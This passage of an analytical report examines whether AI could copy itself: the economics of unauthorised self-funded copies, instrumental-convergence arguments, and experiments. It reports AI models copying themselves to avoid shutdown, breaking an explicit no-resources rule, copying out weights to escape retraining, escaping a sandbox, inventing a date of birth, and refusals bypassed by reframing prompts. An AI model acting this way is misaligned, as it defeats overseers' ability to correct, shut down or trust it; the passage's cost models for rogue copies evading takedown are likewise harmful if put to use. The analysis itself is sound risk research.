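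The matching trends are also weak evidence that the two abilities depend on each other. AI improved at nearly everything between 2023 and 2025, including chemistry questions and laboratory advice, so any two scores from the period would probably have risen together. The Fudan results are more informative because they compare many models at roughly the same time. Models with higher general scores tended to replicate more often, so an AI's general ability is a reasonable guide to whether it could copy itself if somebody gave it a machine. The ability to replicate is a much poorer guide to general ability, because a model can pass a replication test with the skills of a mediocre systems administrator, and a computer worm can replicate without any skills useful in a job.

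## Paying for copies

Somebody has to pay for the computer that each copy runs on. In Palisade's experiment the researchers paid, while worms avoid the cost by taking over other people's machines. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for renting one graphics processor, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would cost $24 to $48 a day to run. To pay this itself, a copy would need to earn money, most obviously by selling its work.

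The ability to earn money is therefore the most direct link between doing human jobs and self-replication. An AI that can do more kinds of work has more ways to pay for copies, and each copy can then earn money too. Labour-automating AI can do any job at least as cheaply as a person, but it might not always earn enough to cover its costs. That depends on what customers would pay for its work once everyone could use the same AI, and on whether it could collect the money.

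### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* sets out what an AI would need in order to live on its own earnings. It describes four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent does | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using accounts and compute that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
| 2. Self-sustaining | Holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | The hosting company shuts down its server, however much money it has |
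| 3. Replicating | Rents more servers and starts copies on them, passing on its keys and memory | Copies disappear faster than new ones start, or its way of earning money stops working |
| 4. Self-sovereign | Also changes its own methods, tools and code as conditions change | Conditions change faster than it can adapt |

Self-funded replication begins at level 3. Level 4 matters for lasting success because websites change their rules and some kinds of work stop being profitable. An agent at that level would test a change to its own code, adopt it, and undo it if earnings fell. Agents are still unreliable at this, and their attempts to improve themselves can damage their existing abilities.

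To reach level 2, an agent must expect its revenue over some period, such as a week, to at least cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the expected revenue. The costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. Failed attempts can be expensive, because an agent that succeeds at one job in five has to cover the cost of five attempts with one fee.

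At level 3, the spawn rate must also exceed the takedown rate:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The spawn rate is the number of new copies each running copy starts per day, and the takedown rate is the fraction of running copies that somebody shuts down per day. An agent that earns a lot of money on a single server meets the revenue condition but has a spawn rate of zero, while a worm can meet the spawning condition without any revenue. For agents that cover their own costs, though, the spawn rate depends on how much money they have left over.

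The cost formula also applies to agents that rent a commercial model (personality self-replication), but in the example below, each copy runs its own weights.

### How a population grows or dies out

The figures in this example are illustrative, although the daily cost is the midpoint of the rental range above. Suppose that a copy costs $36 a day to run and earns $72, and that starting another copy costs $360. It has $36 left over each day, so it can pay for a new copy every 10 days, which is a spawn rate of 0.1. If copies last 20 days on average, the takedown rate is 0.05. The population then grows by about 5% a day and doubles in

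ln 2 / (0.1 − 0.05) ≈ 14 days

Ten copies would become a thousand in about three months. If competition cut earnings to $39.60 a day, 10% above cost, each copy would still cover its costs, but it would need 100 days to save for another copy and would probably be gone long before that. A thousand copies would fall to fewer than twenty in 100 days.

| Daily earnings | Left after costs | Time to save for a copy | Copies paid for in 20 days | Population |
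|---|---|---|---|---|
| $72 | $36 | 10 days | 2 | Doubles in about 14 days |
| $54 | $18 | 20 days | 1 | Holds steady |
| $39.60 | $3.60 | 100 days | 0.2 | Halves in about 17 days |

A population lasts only if the average copy pays for at least one replacement during its life. If c is the daily running cost, K is the cost of starting a copy and L is the average life in days, each copy must earn at least

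c + K / L

per day. In the example this is $54, half as much again as a copy needs to cover its own costs. The formula also shows how defenders could stop a profitable population without touching its income. If copies earned $72 but lasted less than 10 days on average, the population would shrink. If they lasted 200 days, even a 10% profit would be enough for growth, although the population would take about 139 days to double. Spreading copies across many providers and countries tends to make them last longer, since no single company can then shut them all down.

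The example assumes that all copies share a wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes this arrangement and an alternative in which each copy has its own. If each copy had to save the full $360 by itself, and its savings were lost when it was shut down, the population would take about 36 days to double instead of 14. But a shared wallet lets the developer who set it up halt the copying by withdrawing the money.

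In a third arrangement, the copies pay the developer part of their surplus as a tax. If the developer took half of the $36 surplus, the spawn rate would fall to 0.05 and the population would stop growing. People who release such agents to make money therefore have to choose between collecting the money and letting the agents multiply.

### Hanson's argument about wages

Long before AI agents existed, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect earnings to fall in this way. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers "uploads", computer models of particular people's brains that think and work as those people would. An uploaded contract lawyer could have a copy made that was ready to practise law immediately. Suppose she agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. The copy could borrow the money to buy its hardware and repay the loan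 from its wages.

Each new copy competes with the others for contract work, so the pay falls. The lawyer keeps agreeing to copies until the pay reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Wages fall this far even if other uploads refuse to work for so little, because the willing ones can fill the market with their copies. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing uploads, but enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high. A large share of contract lawyers could end up being copies of one person.

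Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of training costs and whatever extra it took to get two good workers to compete. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also applies this reasoning to AI. Machines at first make human workers more productive and raise their wages, but once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall. If anything, the argument is stronger for AI than for uploads. An upload might turn down a miserable life, but a company will keep adding copies of an AI as long as each one brings in more than it costs.

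Competition between copies is a serious problem for the claim that labour-automating AI could always cover its own costs. Suppose that bookkeepers earned $200 a day before AI competed with them, and that a copy of the AI can do the same work for $36. The first unauthorised copy to offer bookkeeping could charge $100 and keep $64 after costs. Once thousands of authorised copies offered the same service, the going rate might be $40. An authorised copy could cover its costs at that rate, because nobody is trying to shut it down. An unauthorised copy would need $54 a day to pay for its eventual replacement as well, and clients would have no reason to pay it more than the going rate.

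An AI that could do every job might therefore still not earn enough to support a growing population of unauthorised copies. The copies could earn money most easily while AI could do valuable work but was still scarce, which might be years before any AI could do every job. In this respect, progress towards full automation could eventually make self-funded replication harder.

Copying an AI doesn't create the chips it runs on, so if chips were scarce, there couldn't be enough authorised copies to push pay down to $40. But chip owners could then raise the rent. If a day's computing let an AI earn $100, the rent would tend to rise towards $100. Whether or not chips were scarce, a copy that rented its hardware would have little left unless the owner charged less than the market rate.

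### Where a surplus could still come from

Hanson's argument depends on competition. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib, he writes that wages would fall to near the cost of hardware if uploads were "competitively supplied". A single developer with the only labour-automating AI could charge much more. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their numbers to keep prices up. He also compared trained uploads to software, which companies sell for far more than the cost of another copy because they have to recover the cost of developing it.

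An unauthorised copy doesn't have to recover that cost. If the developer charged $72 for a day's work that cost $36 to do, the copy could charge $60 and still multiply. This is probably the best reason to think that a stolen AI could support itself by doing good work for willing clients. A model with public weights wouldn't have this advantage, because any company could run the same model and undercut the copy.

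*Self-Sovereign Agent* accepts that earning a living is too hard for today's agents, but argues that they need only make a profit in some narrow kind of work, or some of the time. It expects more work to become profitable for them as running costs fall. But competitors' costs fall too, and a copy benefits only if its own costs fall further. If running a copy cost $18 a day instead of $36, and competition still held earnings to 10% above cost, the copy would have $1.80 left over each day instead of $3.60.

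A self-replicating AI could steal the computing it runs on. A copy on a stolen machine pays no rent and may not need an income, so Hanson's argument doesn't apply to it. The AI's growth then depends on how many poorly defended machines have suitable processors. Theft also gives the machine's owner a reason to look for the copy, which could get the copy shut down sooner, so it may sometimes do better by paying rent.

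Fraud is another source of income that competition between honest workers wouldn't push down to the cost of computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent trying to increase its revenue might find that illicit work pays better, even if its designers never intended this. But fraudsters also compete for victims, and banks could use equally capable AI to catch them.

Copies could also live on investments. Hanson expected total wealth to rise as wages fell, so people who owned shares or property could stop working and still get richer. Copies that bought computers while their work was well paid would keep the money that other copies had to spend on rent. Hanson also thought that, in the long run, the uploads who invested best would outnumber those who copied themselves as fast as they could. A population of AI agents that saved its money might also outlast one that spent everything on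 new copies, if nobody confiscated the savings.

In 2024, METR proposed a threat model that treats "rogue replication" by agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in its own right. *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a speculative scenario, imagined 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, 70% of which existed to earn money, mostly for the people who had released them. Running 100,000 copies at $36 a day each would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or nearly $2 billion if they also had to pay for their replacements, as in the example. November 2026 has now passed, and no such population is publicly known.

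Real agents earn much less. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites one that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. That would not quite have paid for one graphics processor at $36 a day. Other agents have held their own cryptocurrency, but most depended on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty coins.

### Names, accounts and contracts

Banks open accounts for people and registered companies, and an AI that could do all the work of an accountant would still be neither. Identity checks were also among the hardest tasks for the models in RepliBench.

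Cryptocurrency avoids some of this difficulty. Anyone who has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and the system doesn't check whether the spender is a person. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists companies that already accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models, and notes that some cloud services are starting to do the same. An agent could therefore pay for its computing without a bank. Getting paid would be harder, since most businesses that hire a bookkeeper expect to send money to a bank account and see a name on the invoice.

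An agent also can't sue a client who refuses to pay, because courts treat what software does as the responsibility of the people or companies behind it. Nor can it easily borrow, because a lender couldn't take it to court. Hanson's uploads could borrow money to start copies and repay it later, but an unauthorised AI would usually have to save first. In the example, it would have to wait 10 days to start a copy, and about 40% of copies would be shut down in that time.

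A person could help by opening an account or signing a lease for the agent in their own name. The website RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks, and an agent might pay somebody to do this in the same way. But that person would legally own the account, and could empty it with little risk that the agent would report them to the police. The copies would also depend on that person's continued cooperation, and an agent that pays its own costs is supposed to avoid that kind of dependence.

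Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, has given this kind of help openly. It opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop and its two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company's founders signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm that another agent runs, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both agents do a manager's job, but neither business could have opened without people to sign the lease.

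Governments could make these barriers higher or lower. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, new laws require cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly, but many rogue AIs get around the checks by hacking, paying people or stealing identities. These checks may still be useful, because evading them raises the price of each new copy. If the price in the example rose from $360 to $800, even copies earning $72 a day would die out.

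*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers giving such agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them, freeze their funds or require them to carry insurance. The aim is to let injured people sue the agent when its developer has disappeared. But if courts could enforce an agent's debts, lending to it would also be safer, so the same law could make it easier for agents to pay for their own replication.

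### Agents that have run businesses

Project Vend was the earliest well-known test of whether an AI agent could run a business. Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, let the staff talk it into steep discounts, and at one point claimed to be human. Newer models did better in a second phase. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* attributes much of the improvement to checklists and procedures, such as looking up costs before quoting a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, cut discounts by 80% but tripled refunds.

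In another test, at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices in December 2025, an agent started with $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Results have been much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to set prices, deal with late deliveries and refunds, and find and bargain with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best result, finishing with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, a profit of about $41 a day. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times as much.

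A profit of $41 a day would just cover the $36 rent in the example, but the score doesn't deduct the cost of running the model, and GPT-6 Astra's weights aren't public. GLM-5.2 is a better guide to what a copy running its own weights could do. It finished with $8,313.78, a profit of about $21 a day. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, so unless somebody compressed them, it would need at least thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even at the example's rate of $1 to $2 an hour per processor, the rent would be roughly $310 to $620 a day. One installation can serve many agents at once, but they would have to run about 15 to 30 such vending machines to cover the rent.

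Another version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines in the same place. Claude Opus 5 made about $7,000 in one round, according to TechFeed, compared with an average of $11,182 when it had no rivals. This fits Hanson's argument, although one round is weak evidence. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.6 got its competitors to agree on prices and sold bottled water for $3. Three or four agents might be able to protect their earnings this way, but it would be much harder for thousands.

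Models have done worse when running a larger simulated company. Researchers at Princeton built CEO-Bench, in which an agent starts with a million dollars and manages a software company for 500 simulated days. It must infer what customers want from signs such as cancellations and complaints, and its mistakes may not show up for weeks. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt, and that a simple set of fixed rules beat nearly all of them.

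In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 of real money per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they made 12 sales worth $825.91 in total. All 15 businesses lost money, for a combined loss of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, including building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business.

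Seventy-seven hours is a short time to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money after three days of advertising. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its ads into sales, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have more than doubled, and its five businesses together would have come close to covering their costs, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders and running the model. Models may therefore not have to improve much before some can make a profit on work like this.

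They would still have to get past identity checks. Andon Labs gave every business a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments, but the agents ran into trouble whenever a website required identity information. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, and Microsoft blocked its advertising account because it had no identity documents, according to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*. Astra wouldn't accept terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Neon never asked for help, but it twice made up a date of birth.

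## Autonomy and the disposition to replicate

Andon Labs' agents ran their businesses for three days with little help and spent real money without asking permission. People call both of these autonomy, and they also use the word for pursuing aims that nobody assigned. The agents did not obviously do that, since Andon Labs had told them to make money. An AI with the skill, access and resources to copy itself still won't do so unless it is disposed to, and labour-automating AI might be autonomous in some of these senses without that disposition.

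### Three meanings of autonomy

Labour-automating AI must, by definition, be able to work for long periods without help. AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete without human direction, measured by how long an expert would take, grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. A system could work alone for a year with no disposition to copy itself, but it would probably encounter many problems that a second copy would solve, and nobody would be watching how it solved them.

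Only an owner can give an AI the authority to commit money and machines. An AI may be able to do everything a purchasing manager does long before any company gives it a budget. But an AI that can't buy anything is of little use as a purchasing manager, so companies that want AI to do managerial jobs have a strong reason to grant the authority. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. The listings don't show how many companies used the tools. Authority to commit money and machines gives an AI some of the access and resources it would need to replicate, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to do so.

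People disagree about whether doing all human work requires an AI to pursue aims that nobody assigned, partly because "aims" can mean either intermediate steps or ultimate goals. A hotel manager whose job is to keep the rooms full may decide to repaint the lobby as a means to that end, though nobody assigned the repainting. Labour-automating AI must be able to choose its own means like this, since many jobs consist of little else. It is much less clear that it needs ultimate aims of its own, as the manager might have of retiring early. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks it far from obvious that a very capable AI must be an agent with goals in the world at all, but still expects people to build such agents because they can substitute for human labour.

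### Copies as a means to almost any end

The best-known argument that AI would copy itself unasked assumes only that it chooses its own means. Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* with the example of a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of the effect on other people. It would do these things as a means to its goal in chess; for example, it can't win any more games once it is turned off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and copies would allow more chess, then it should try to make copies.

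Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. Applied to replication, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI pursues a goal that extends into the future.
2. For almost any such goal, survival, resources and more copies would raise the chance of achieving it.
3. A capable AI will recognise this.
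4. An AI that pursues a goal takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
5. Therefore, unless something outweighs the benefit, a capable AI will tend to keep itself running, gather resources and make copies.

Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant AI could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. We therefore can't assume that an intelligent AI will have goals that rule out copying itself.

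Copies help because software doesn't need to preserve any particular running instance of itself. Bostrom points out that such an agent only needs something with its goals to survive, and an exact duplicate has the same goals. Copying therefore lets it survive with little effort. Bostrom extends the reasoning to the industrial grade. An AI that could build a self-replicating spacecraft would need to build only one, and its descendants could gather resources from other solar systems. Because the AI would have to build so little itself, expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use.

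The fourth premise needs more defence than it usually gets. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defended it with the example of somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could spend a lot of money travelling in circles and end up no better off. Omohundro argued that an AI that examined itself would want to remove such flaws and would end up choosing whatever had the highest expected value by its own standards. Tarsney assumes that agents behave like this but is sceptical of arguments that they must. An AI with a few inconsistent preferences might never meet a situation in which they do it much harm.

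Bostrom also doubts that Omohundro's word "drive" is apt. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do so, and they would stop if the tax were abolished. A disposition to replicate that arose in this way would likewise depend on circumstances. An AI with plenty of computing power could lack the disposition until its server began to fail.

### What the theorems prove

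Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose the agent must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave, and the other to a room with two places where it can stay as long as it likes. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward should choose the room in the other four. If the room had 99 places, shutdown would be the best choice in only one case in a hundred.

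Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is 2/3 on average.

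"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most ways of distributing rewards make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. It only conjectures that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. The theorems don't mention copying, but they might apply to it. If copies were free, having one would never reduce an agent's options, because the agent could always delete it, and the agent could also carry on if somebody shut the original down. But a real copy costs money to run, and making one may alarm the agent's owners.

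The theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. The proofs also give equal weight to every way of distributing the rewards, whereas developers try to choose rewards that produce good behaviour.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows a problem with counting states in this way. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has two, Dreamland is optimal in about 98% of cases (100/102). If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But a sensible agent might treat all 100 states as much the same, in which case we can't use the number of states to predict whether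 agents will avoid shutdown either. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's simpler observation that a chess robot can't play after somebody has switched it off.

Using weaker assumptions, Tarsney found that on several definitions of power, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. For example, suppose ten outcomes are possible. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome should choose the first option, and an agent that cares only about achieving one outcome should choose the second.

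If an AI makes an unauthorised copy of itself, the copy might survive if the AI's owners shut the original down, but the owners might also discover the copy and take away the access that the original needs for its work. Whether copying is worth the risk depends on the AI's goal. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and much less well when it is one of many agents that can stop each other.

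### Reasons an AI might not copy itself

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which itself relies partly on instrumental convergence, concedes a similar point to another critic, Gallow. Showing that an agent's goals give it a reason to do something, without showing how strong that reason is, isn't enough to predict that the agent will do it.

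This objection is stronger against the claim Thorstad is discussing, that AI would permanently disempower humanity, than against the claim that AI would copy itself. Only an AI with terrible values would be willing to disempower humanity to reach its goals, but an AI with quite good values might refuse to harm anyone and still see nothing wrong with keeping a backup copy of itself on an idle server.

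Another objection is that most work is bounded. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips seems to have no use for a copy of itself once it has made them. Bostrom replies that it could always use more resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. But this holds only if the AI's goal includes no penalty for checking. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake and each check makes that chance ten times smaller. The first check removes 0.9 percentage points of risk, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If each check carries a penalty equivalent to 0.01 points of risk, the AI should stop after two. Adding a small penalty for computing to the goal of an AI with a bounded task would therefore make it stop early.

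Some systems may have no lasting goals. The specialised services in Drexler's proposal stop when they finish a task, so the first premise is false of them. But some jobs, such as running a power grid, have no natural end and require acting today to prepare for next year. At least some systems that automate labour must therefore pursue long-term goals, even if they drop those goals when the job ends. Air and colleagues point out that developers are already training models to pursue goals over longer periods, and that an agent with a long task does better the longer it survives.

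Developers could also train an AI to treat staying within its permissions as a goal in itself. Omohundro was pessimistic about such constraints. He argued that a system given a revulsion to changing its own code, for instance, might build another program to make the changes. That seems right for a system that treats the rule as an obstacle to its real goal, but a system whose real goal includes obeying its owners would gain nothing by evading their restrictions.

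The main question is whether training produces that goal or only something that resembles it. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent with a difficult job. Even an obedient AI has to guess what its owners would allow when their instructions don't cover a case. If they tell it to keep a service running whatever happens, it could reasonably conclude that they would approve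 of a backup copy of itself.

### Tests of what agents do unasked

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents very similar instructions, none of which mentioned copying. They tested 21 models on a cluster (a group of servers that share work), with ten trials per task for each model. In the first task, the agent was a service that answered requests, and it had to bring its workload back to a healthy level when traffic rose. In the second, it had to keep its service available while an automated process shut down instances to save resources.

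The study is best known for finding that over half of the models showed a strong tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Other writers sometimes report this as over half attempting to replicate, but the finding concerns agents that made more copies than the task needed. Far more than half made some copies. In the first task, all 13 model set-ups in the main results did so in at least seven of ten trials. This is expected, because starting more instances is the ordinary way to handle heavy traffic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which describes a similar test, says that the agent has to form the intention to replicate by itself, which is strictly true, though the task leaves it few other options.

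The share of trials with too many copies changed dramatically between the two tasks.

| Model | Too many copies under heavy traffic | Too many copies under threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

With only ten trials, a difference of 20 or 30 percentage points could be due to chance, but a rise from 0% to 90% can't plausibly be. A developer who tested these models only under heavy traffic would have ranked them in nearly the opposite order from one who tested them only under threat of shutdown. A model's disposition to replicate therefore varies with the situation, and a single test can't measure it.

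In seven of ten trials under threat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate service that the shutdown process would not reach. The instructions had made availability the agent's "primary mission", and Zhang and colleagues counted a separate service as completing the task. The result fits the argument about means very well, but it provides no evidence that the model valued its own survival for any other reason. The Claude and GPT models also ran on their developers' computers throughout. Their weights did not move, so their copies were closer to personality self-replication.

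Zhang and colleagues then repeated the first task with an added rule that the agent must not consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten, although Zhang and colleagues say in their discussion that the Claude models as a group complied. One version of Qwen3-32b copied itself in nine. The agents that copied themselves broke an explicit rule, but the rule was hard to reconcile with the task, since an overloaded service can hardly recover without using more resources.

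In a further version, the agent also learned that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that self-preservation can override a rule, but one extra trial is no basis for that conclusion.

AISI has tested more than 30 leading models and reported in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results, because an agent that copies itself to handle its assigned traffic is hardly acting spontaneously. AISI also warns that even a perfect score on its replication tests would not show that a model would try to replicate unprompted.

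The absence of attempts is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a rare disposition to replicate. If testers saw no attempts in 3,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about one in a thousand (a standard upper limit is three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, a company that ran a million agents might see a thousand attempts. AISI also found that a few models behaved differently when they detected a test, so test results may not match behaviour in real use.

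Other researchers have induced escape attempts by giving a model a particular reason to leave. Air and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus learned from training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Bostrom's argument predicts this behaviour, because an agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to achieve them. The result also complicates the proposal to train AI to have good aims, because the developer had trained the model to avoid harm, and that aim apparently gave it a reason to escape.

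In 2026, AI companies also disclosed cases of agents exceeding their permissions. In one that Air and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited real security weaknesses it had found and got out of the sealed environment it was running in, but it did not copy its weights. An agent may exceed its permissions just to finish its work, so such cases are weak evidence about whether AI has aims of its own. They are better evidence about what access agents can gain. A company that relies on restricted permissions to prevent replication is assuming that its agents will respect them or can't get past them.

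### When people supply the disposition

An AI doesn't need any inclination to replicate if a person tells it to. The Morris worm had no goals and copied itself because its author had programmed it to. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as a separate danger from AI that replicates on its own initiative, and one that faces fewer obstacles. An AI acting alone would have to obtain its own weights, which its developer may be guarding. A person can download a model with public weights, rent the first machine and instruct the model to replicate. Criminals and groups linked to governments already have reasons to do this, such as espionage, evading sanctions, or keeping access to computers after defenders have discovered a break-in.

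The copies also have to receive the instruction. In Palisade's chain of four machines, each copy received the original instruction from the one before it, so the disposition to replicate was passed on as a short text alongside the weights. The chain would have ended if any copy had refused.

Refusals were common but inconsistent. Air and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none of 114 runs against the second, and in 78% of runs against the targets at the third step. They varied the wording and got past some refusals by presenting the task as a competition or a safety test. Someone who has a model's weights can also remove much of its safety training by training it further.

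Even so, frequent refusals could stop a population from growing. The copies that earned $72 a day in the earlier example had a spawn rate of 0.1 and a takedown rate of 0.05. If 62% of them refused to make further copies, the average spawn rate would fall to 0.038 and the population would shrink. But this protection might not last. If the wording of the instruction varied a little between copies and each copy passed on its own version, versions that rarely led to refusals would produce more copies and come to dominate. The population would become more disposed to replicate even if no copy aimed for this.

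AI can start replicating if just one person releases an agent that can survive and multiply. A forecast of whether AI will replicate must therefore account for both the aims that leading developers give their models and everyone who can run a capable model, including people who want the copies to spread.

### What disposition adds in each direction

The definition of labour-automating AI does not include a disposition to replicate. Such an AI could do every job for decades without starting a copy that nobody had requested. But people would request copies constantly, because installing more AI would be routine work in an economy that ran on it. Most replication would therefore be authorised. The difficulty would be keeping it authorised when agents had long-running jobs, large budgets and the freedom to choose their own means. Evidence that today's models seldom copy themselves unasked is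 only limited reassurance, because most of them have not had such jobs, budgets or freedom for long.

An AI's disposition to replicate is very little evidence that it could do all human work. A computer worm copies itself at every opportunity and can do nothing else. In his account of instrumental convergence, Bostrom includes better reasoning and better technology among the things useful for most goals, so an AI that copied itself to serve some larger goal would have a reason to learn new kinds of work, especially work that pays. But it could have a reason to learn surgery and still be unable to do it. An AI whose only goal was to have more copies might do better to stay small, since a small model fits on more machines.

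## Reproducing the chips, power and machines that AI runs on

A small model can run on more machines than a large one, but only while somebody keeps making machines. All the copies described so far ran on hardware that people had built, and they would have stopped if people had stopped supplying electricity. An AI at the industrial grade would have to make the machines and supply the electricity itself. That work includes so much of what people do for a living that self-replication and labour automation overlap most at this grade.

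The best-known description of such a system is Cotra's self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems with its own chips, power supply and robots that would keep growing if every person died. Her definition, from the January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, requires the AI to be deployed as well as capable. If people were still repairing the power stations by hand when they died, an AI that knew how to do the repairs might not have enough robots to take over in time. Cotra expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short, because AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

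Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed something similar in December 2024 as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he defined AGI as an AI that could continue civilisation after all humans had disappeared, given robot bodies. Because Buterin assumes the AI has these bodies, it could meet his definition, but not Cotra's, while people still did all the physical work. Labour-automating AI should come close to meeting Buterin's definition, since it can do every job that a civilisation pays for, but it would not be self-sufficient until somebody had built the robots and put them to work.

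### From quartz to a running copy

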